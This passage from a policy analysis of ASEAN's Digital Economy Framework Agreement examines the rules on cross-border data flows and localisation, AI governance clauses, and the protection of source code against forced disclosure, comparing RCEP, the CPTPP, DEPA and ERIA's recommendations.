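- it does not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably, or disguise a restriction on trade
- it restricts the location of computing facilities no more than the objective requires

The tax order would probably be hard to defend on the last point. Watanabe and colleagues observed that a country can let firms store records abroad if their local offices can open them on request, so a panel could reasonably conclude that local servers are more than tax collection requires. The government might still win with evidence that remote access had failed, for example because firms without a local office had ignored its requests. The CPTPP therefore permits some localisation, but a government has to be able to justify it to a panel.

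Even this stricter rule does not remove restrictions by itself. Vietnam signed the CPTPP in 2018 and introduced its storage decree four years later. Another member has to object and be willing to start a dispute with a trading partner. Watanabe and colleagues do not discuss how often that would happen within ASEAN.

### The case for keeping control of data

Governments have good reasons to resist a CPTPP-level rule. Once a hospital sends its records abroad, its patients depend on the law and the regulator of the receiving country, because a regulator in Manila cannot inspect a server in Phnom Penh. The hospital's contract with the foreign firm may promise protection, but it does little to protect patients if the firm ignores it or goes bankrupt.

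ERIA's findings support the security argument. If every member state can demand data from firms without explicit safeguards, a government that lets a defence supplier store its files in a neighbouring country exposes them to that neighbour's officials, so keeping the files at home is rational.

Governments may also want to keep their freedom to regulate, because technology changes faster than treaties and they may need rules that nobody foresaw when they signed. Under the CPTPP, a panel of trade specialists could decide whether a privacy rule goes further than it needs to. A small ministry might drop a good rule because it can't afford to defend it. For a country with few inspectors, a crude local storage requirement may also be the only rule it can enforce, even if a richer country could reach the same goal with a less restrictive one.

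Watanabe and colleagues accept that each country has the right to regulate, but they argue that the CPTPP's exceptions leave room for measures with a real public purpose and that governments often have less costly options, such as requiring firms to hold an international cybersecurity certificate. Minimum standards would partly address the privacy objection by ensuring that data had some protection wherever it went. Storing data locally also does not protect people from their own government.

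This is a good answer on privacy, provided that the standards take effect before data is transferred. The paper does not specify this order, and a treaty that allowed transfers first would leave the hospital's patients without that protection. ERIA's answer is weaker on security because its proposed limits on government access would not cover the defence supplier's business files. However, the CPTPP has a general security exception, outside its digital chapter, that lets each government judge when it applies, so a CPTPP-level agreement need not force those files abroad.

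The objection about small ministries is the hardest to answer. Training and money would help, but governments with more lawyers will always have an advantage when a legal standard requires evidence.

Supporters of open data flows accept part of this argument. In June 2026, Teo accepted that restrictions may be necessary to protect personal information and national security, but warned that overly burdensome rules make it harder for smaller firms to expand, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption*. The dispute is mostly about who decides whether a restriction is excessive, and RCEP and the CPTPP differ on this question.

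### Contracts and certificates

ERIA also recommended tools that leave national laws in place. In January 2021 ASEAN endorsed model contractual clauses, which are standard terms that a firm can put into its contract with a recipient of personal data abroad. The clauses save small firms from negotiating such terms from scratch.

The legal effect of ASEAN's contract clauses for data transfers depends on each country. Singapore and Thailand had introduced the clauses by January 2025, but many other members had not recognised them as a lawful basis for transfers, so a firm could sign them and still break national law. Watanabe and colleagues recommended that countries write the clauses into their laws or guidelines, make the versions as similar as possible and publish any remaining differences.

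Oikawa's 2024 brief emphasized certification more. The Cross-Border Privacy Rules system began among Asia-Pacific economies in 2011. Under it, a firm obtains a certificate that it meets agreed privacy standards, and participating countries can rely on that certificate when data moves between them. The system does not replace domestic law. The Philippines and Singapore already took part, and Oikawa wanted every ASEAN member to join its global successor. He also proposed joint "regulatory sandboxes", in which firms test new privacy technology, such as ways of making data anonymous, against several countries' rules at once.

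Oikawa presented these ideas as ways to put into practice "Data Free Flow with Trust", a slogan that Japan's prime minister Shinzo Abe introduced in 2019 for letting data move while protecting privacy and security. Japan was promoting the global certificate and is ERIA's main funder. The brief discloses Japan's role, which does not make the advice wrong but may help to explain why certification came first on Oikawa's list.

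Contracts and certificates are easier for governments to accept than a CPTPP-level rule because they leave more of a country's existing rules in place. For the same reason, they can't replace such a rule. If Vietnam requires a firm to store data in the country, signing a standard contract does not lift the requirement.

### What governments seem to have agreed on data flows

Under ASEAN's *Framework for Negotiating DEFA* (2023), no provision may detract from the relevant terms of other ASEAN agreements or of "ASEAN Plus" agreements with outside partners. That presumably makes RCEP a minimum standard. The mandate did not push governments towards the CPTPP, which is not an ASEAN agreement and which only four ASEAN members had signed.

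In November 2025, after ministers announced substantial conclusion, Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO, predicted that the data rules would probably mirror RCEP's and that Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam would keep their localisation requirements. Its report, *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement Substantially Concluded* (2025), also listed mechanisms for lawful data transfers among the agreement's contents, but didn't say whether these include the model clauses. Officials settled the last issues six months later. Data flows and personal data protection were among the subjects that needed the extra time, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *What ASEAN’s New Digital Architecture Means for Canada*.

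In a June 2026 summary republished by Wired-Gov, techUK expected the agreement to ban only "unnecessary" data localisation. Both older treaties could be described in the same way, so the ban's effect depends on who decides what is unnecessary. If each government decides for itself, the tax order survives, as it does under RCEP. If a panel can decide, the agreement is close to what ERIA recommended.

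Cepeda reported Gan's example of willing countries opening data flows sector by sector, subject to safeguards. This fits somewhat better with the weaker version, because under a CPTPP-level rule firms could already move data in most sectors unless a government justified a restriction, and a smaller group would have less need to open sectors one at a time. But Gan may have been thinking of practical projects, such as a shared system for bank data, that would build on a strong general rule.

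How DEFA is enforced could matter as much as its wording. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada expected it to rely more on coordination between regulators, training and gradual implementation than on formal dispute settlement. If so, even an exception copied word for word from the CPTPP would work much like RCEP's, because no panel would ask the government to justify its tax order.

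## Artificial intelligence and source code

In November 2023, two months after the DEFA talks opened, ERIA researchers Isono and Prilliadi argued that the agreement should include artificial intelligence (AI). Their paper, *Accelerating Artificial Intelligence Discussions in ASEAN* (2023), gave five reasons for ASEAN to move quickly. Some member states were far better prepared for AI than others. Workers whose jobs it replaced would need retraining. Systems trained mostly on data from rich countries might suit Southeast Asia badly. The European Union was about to introduce AI rules that smaller firms could struggle to meet. The DEFA talks also gave governments an opportunity to discuss these issues. Isono and Prilliadi thought an AI provision would not be enough by itself, because ASEAN also had to decide how AI fitted into its other digital policies.

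Isono and Prilliadi's discussion of definitions is probably the most useful part for anyone drafting a treaty. They pointed out that a broad definition of AI burdens unrelated businesses, while a narrow one soon goes out of date. The European Commission's 2021 proposal defined AI partly by a list of techniques in an annex, and critics complained that it covered a lot of ordinary software. By May 2023 the EU had changed the definition. Eleven governments would find it harder than the EU to keep correcting a definition, which is a good reason to make a treaty's AI article general.

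### Six strategies and a chart

*Harnessing AI for ASEAN's Future* (Prilliadi, 2025), a four-page brief published in May, makes recommendations based on the case. It starts from the finding that only six of the ten countries then in ASEAN had an explicit AI strategy: Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. The others relied on broader digital plans, which Prilliadi thought left risks such as biased algorithms poorly covered.

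A chart in the brief compares each country's score for governance and ethics with the share of GDP that AI might add by 2030. The scores come from the 2024 edition of an index of governments' readiness for AI by the consultancy Oxford Insights, and the GDP figures come from a 2020 study by the consultancy Kearney and the Singaporean investor EDBI. According to Prilliadi, countries with AI strategies have better governance scores and can expect larger economic gains. Prilliadi accepts that governance is not the only factor, but takes the pattern as a sign that national AI policies improve governance and so support AI's economic potential.

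The chart can't support a conclusion that strong. It has ten points at most, so one or two unusual countries could create the pattern. Singapore is an obvious candidate, since it leads the region in readiness and is also its richest economy. Richer countries with stronger civil services tend to write better rules and adopt AI sooner, whether or not the rules help. Brunei, which is rich but had no strategy, would be an exception to examine, but one country couldn't show whether the rules help adoption.

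A bigger problem is that the economic figures are forecasts from 2020, before ChatGPT and before most of the six strategies existed, so a strategy published in 2021 or 2022 cannot have raised them. If the forecasters assumed that better-governed countries would adopt AI faster, the chart may partly reflect that assumption. A more informative study would follow the same countries before and after they adopted a strategy, and compare them with neighbours that had none.

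The case for common rules holds without the chart, however, because it rests mainly on the cost to firms of meeting different requirements in each country. Those differences have grown since the brief came out. *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms* (Kashyap, 2026) describes Vietnam's AI law, the first comprehensive one in Southeast Asia, which took effect on 1 March 2026. The law places stricter requirements, such as testing and human oversight, on systems that could do more harm. Companies have a year to bring their existing systems into line, or 18 months for systems in hospitals, schools and banks. Thailand has a draft bill. In May 2025, the main difference was that some countries had a strategy and others didn't. Now a firm selling the same software in Vietnam and Laos faces binding duties in Vietnam and perhaps none in Laos.

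### One recommendation for the treaty

Prilliadi recommended that DEFA include flexible frameworks for AI and other emerging technologies, based on ethical principles and aligned with global standards. The standards Prilliadi named for ASEAN to follow were the OECD and G20 AI principles and a UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics. Prilliadi's other four recommendations do not concern what the treaty should contain.

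The other four are programmes for ASEAN or its governments:

- training in AI for workers and officials, with priority for less developed countries and underserved groups
- help for small firms, including tax benefits, grants and regulatory sandboxes for AI
- datasets that reflect the region's cultures and languages, along the lines of Singapore's and Thailand's language model projects
- incentives for greener data centres and power grids

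These four measures respond to real problems. Data centres already used 7% of Singapore's electricity, for example, and Prilliadi cited a forecast of 12% by 2030. But governments could take all four measures without DEFA, so their adoption wouldn't necessarily be a result of the treaty. Without them, a treaty article on ethical principles will do little for a small shop in Phnom Penh that can't afford the software.

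The treaty recommendation is also loose enough that almost any AI article would satisfy it. Prilliadi described fragmented policy as the main obstacle and wanted DEFA to harmonise it, but asked for a "flexible" framework and did not specify what a country would have to do. Flexibility is reasonable for a technology that changes this quickly, but countries can use it to keep the differences that harmonisation is meant to remove.

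### What an AI clause commits a country to

Article 8.2 of DEPA is typical of such articles. In it, members recognise that AI is spreading and that governance frameworks for its safe and responsible use are important. They "shall endeavour to" promote the adoption of these frameworks and, when adopting them, to take account of internationally recognised principles, including transparency, fairness and explainability (that people can understand how a system reached its result).

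The word "endeavour" makes the duty much weaker. If the article required that each country "shall adopt" a framework, a government without one would be in breach, and another member could prove it by showing that no framework existed. A government that "shall endeavour" to promote frameworks only has to try. If Laos had accepted this duty, it could probably meet it by translating a guide and sending officials to a workshop, even if no Lao company changed anything. Doing nothing might still be a breach, but another country seems unlikely to bring a case over it.

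Prilliadi found similar clauses elsewhere and described them as non-binding. The AI provisions in the free trade agreement between the United Kingdom and Australia, for instance, are about cooperating on international standards and governance frameworks. The UK's digital trade agreement with Ukraine emphasises exchanging information, research and good practices. Such clauses can be useful because officials who meet regularly may write more compatible rules, but a firm can't rely on the clauses to get its product accepted abroad.

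ASEAN already has the kind of framework that DEPA's article encourages. Its 2024 Guide on AI Governance and Ethics contains voluntary advice for organisations that develop or use AI, and ASEAN later expanded it to cover generative AI. The legal scholar Han-Wei Liu described ASEAN's guides as a voluntary floor that largely agrees with the principles of bodies such as the OECD and UNESCO, in an abstract reproduced in *Liu on AI Governance in ASEAN* (Solum, 2026). ASEAN's members are therefore already close to global standards on paper.

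An article like DEPA's would give governments a reason to promote the guide without making it binding. To turn the guide's principles into obligations, DEFA would have to require each country to apply them in its own law or policy. Watanabe and colleagues had suggested a similar step for personal data, with minimum standards based on principles ASEAN already followed. Prilliadi wrote about using DEFA to embed international principles in ASEAN's AI policies, but didn't propose making them binding.

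A binding version would have been difficult to negotiate anyway. Putra (2024) noted that ASEAN's members have diverse political systems and different rules on access to online information, and had developed only a limited common view of AI. They could all support fairness as a principle in a voluntary guide, but they might have disagreed a good deal about what it required of a government's own systems.

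### Keeping source code secret

A rule on source code could affect AI more than an article on AI does, because it can be a firm prohibition. Source code is the set of human-readable instructions that programmers write. Many trade agreements now include source code protection, which forbids a government from demanding a foreign firm's code as a condition of letting the firm sell or use its software in the country.

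Firms want this protection mainly because other legal protections are incomplete. Copyright covers the code a programmer writes, but not the idea behind it. Patents expire, and some machine learning methods may be too abstract to patent. Companies therefore often rely on secrecy, which they can lose permanently if an official passes the code to a local competitor. The Hinrich Foundation, which promotes international trade, wanted DEFA to guarantee protection for the code of businesses from partner economies.

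ERIA took a position on this in a further brief, *Shaping Source Code Provision in DEFA* (Mahusin and Prilliadi, 2025), published in December 2025. The brief recommended banning forced disclosure while giving regulators and courts an explicit right to see code when they need it. It distinguished disclosure, where the code spreads more widely, from access, where an authority examines the code under controlled conditions, which is often enough for a government to do its job.

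Their comparison of existing agreements shows how much the exceptions vary:

| Agreement | Ban on forced disclosure | What regulators may do | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPTPP | Yes | Require changes to code so that it complies with the law, with no explicit right to see it | Not mentioned |
| Singapore–UK | Yes | See code for investigations, enforcement and court cases | Protected where expressed in the code |
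| EU–Singapore | Yes | See code before a product goes on sale as well as afterwards | Not mentioned |
| DEPA | No binding rule | No limit from the agreement | Not covered |

The differences matter for ride-hailing, for example. Isono and Prilliadi reported that Grab, a Singapore-based company, uses more than 50 factors to match passengers with drivers, including the time of day and when drivers' shifts end. Suppose an Indonesian regulator suspected that a foreign app gave less work to drivers who took days off. The regulator could ask the company for an explanation, but it might want to check the answer against the source code.

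Under a rule like the CPTPP's, if the regulator threatened to suspend the app until the company disclosed its source code, the company's home government could argue that this was a condition for market access that the treaty forbids. The regulator might be able to rely on the CPTPP's general exceptions, but it would have to show that they applied. Under the Singapore–UK wording, the regulator could ask to see the code for its investigation, provided that it protected the code from unauthorised disclosure.

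Even that exception may come too late for medical software. A health ministry would want to check a program that recommends cancer treatments before any hospital uses it, when there is no harm yet to investigate. Mahusin and Prilliadi therefore wanted DEFA to allow access before sale for high-risk systems, as the EU–Singapore agreement does.

The Foundation for Media Alternatives reported that civil society groups had similar worries in October 2025. They feared that the agreement would limit governments' ability to audit source code and algorithms for bias and discrimination in sectors such as finance, energy and transport. ERIA's proposal would address much of this concern if negotiators wrote the exception broadly enough. The groups could reasonably reply that DEFA would be safer if, like DEPA, it had no source code rule. Mahusin and Prilliadi noted that the United States had withdrawn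 its source code proposal from the e-commerce talks at the World Trade Organization, so ASEAN would not have been alone in leaving one out.

Source code alone, however, often reveals little about a modern AI system, because the system's behaviour depends heavily on its training data and the numerical values the model learned from that data. A regulator looking for bias in a lending model may learn more by testing it on thousands of sample applications than by reading the program. A narrow ban on requiring source code disclosure would still allow most of these checks. The risk is greater if the treaty also protects algorithms and a company can persuade a panel that "algorithm" covers the trained model. Mahusin and Prilliadi were right to warn negotiators about extending the protection to algorithms without understanding the effect on oversight.

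Several countries had laws that such a ban could disrupt. Indonesia requires suppliers of customised public-sector software to hand over the code or deposit it with a third party, so that an agency can maintain the system if the supplier disappears. In Malaysia, investigators can obtain code in a criminal case with a magistrate's warrant. ERIA's brief is not entirely consistent on procurement rules like Indonesia's. Its key messages place public procurement outside the ban, but under its detailed recommendations negotiators would only assess whether to exclude it. A definite exclusion would be much safer for Indonesia's rule.

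The brief came out two months after ministers announced that negotiations were substantially concluded. Negotiators were still working on some articles, so ERIA was not necessarily too late, but by then it would have been easier to adjust an exception than to introduce a new subject. Four ASEAN members had already accepted the CPTPP's ban, and Indonesia had accepted one in its agreement with Australia. No public summary of the signed agreement mentions source code.

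### Workshops and a meeting with ministers

On 9 and 10 December 2025, ERIA held a workshop on AI and digital trade in Vientiane with Laos's Ministry of Industry and Commerce. The workshop was supported by Australia and aimed to prepare Laos to negotiate and carry out DEFA, according to ERIA (2025). A deputy head of the ministry's negotiations department opened the event. On the first day, a ministry official presented the timetable for signing DEFA, and an ERIA economist explained ASEAN's plans for AI. The second day included company managers and a UNESCO speaker, who shared early recommendations from an assessment of Laos's readiness for AI. ERIA reported no proposed treaty wording or joint recommendations from the workshop.

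An earlier workshop for Lao officials, in May 2025, covered digital products, cybersecurity and cooperation on emerging technologies. The country's technology ministry and central bank took part, and Australia again gave support. In its account of the event, ERIA called itself "a knowledge partner to the DEFA negotiations". The negotiators have not publicly confirmed this description, but it suggests a closer relationship than simply publishing papers. ERIA held another workshop in Cambodia in March 2026, two months before senior officials settled the last issues.

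These events probably helped implementation more than drafting. ERIA's papers describe Laos and Cambodia as among the least prepared countries, and their officials will have to apply whatever the agreement requires. Most of the text was settled by December 2025. Teaching Lao negotiators about AI could have affected the remaining articles, but there is no evidence that it did.

ERIA had a more senior audience in August 2025, at a ministerial roundtable in Kuala Lumpur during Malaysia's ASEAN AI summit. Aladdin Rillo, one of ERIA's managing directors, called for common AI standards so that national systems could work together, and for trusted data flows with rules for each sector. According to ERIA (2025), Malaysia's digital minister chaired the meeting, and ASEAN's secretary-general attended, along with ministers or representatives from Brunei, Cambodia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand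 and Vietnam. The meeting adopted a chairman's statement, but ERIA does not attribute any part of it to Rillo. Like ERIA's 2024 session with digital ministers, the roundtable was at most an indirect way to reach the negotiators.

### What the signed agreement seems to contain on AI

Before the text was settled, outside observers had quite different expectations of DEFA. In a 2025 report, the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, expected the agreement to require common safeguards for high-impact AI models and testbeds, where developers try out systems in controlled conditions. JETRO expected frameworks for cooperation on emerging technologies and predicted that exemptions would weaken the agreement's binding commitments.

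The official accounts since then fit JETRO's forecast better. The 2023 negotiating framework listed AI as a topic for cooperation. Nuval reported that at the signing, the Philippine government again listed emerging technologies as an area of cooperation, with AI as a means to promote innovation. Cepeda used the stronger-sounding wording that the agreement establishes common rules on several subjects, including AI, but gave no example of an AI rule. Neither account mentions testbeds or safeguards for particular models. Gan's suggestions for the first projects did not include AI either.

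Researchers at CEIAS, a Slovak institute, have had the closest look at DEFA's text, because one of them had access to a preliminary version for *Preparing for DEFA* (2026). They judged that version more detailed than RCEP, and even more restrictive, on nine subjects, including the governance of AI and other emerging technologies, but warned that the final version might differ. This is better evidence than a forecast, and it makes it unlikely that DEFA only mentions AI in passing. But RCEP has no article on AI, so even a page of promises to cooperate would be more detailed.

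A September 2026 report from Vietnam's state radio, VOV's *DEFA sắp được ký kết* (2026), is consistent with JETRO's account. It reports that ASEAN economic officials were calling for a common policy on the responsible use of AI after the text was settled and two months before the planned signing. They would have had less reason to do so if the agreement already contained common safeguards, though they may have wanted to build on existing ones.

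DEFA probably has a fairly detailed AI article made up mostly of promises to cooperate. No official summary gives the wording, so the International Telecommunication Union's forecast could still prove right on some point. For now, Vietnam's own law sets out what a company must do before selling a high-risk AI system in Hanoi.
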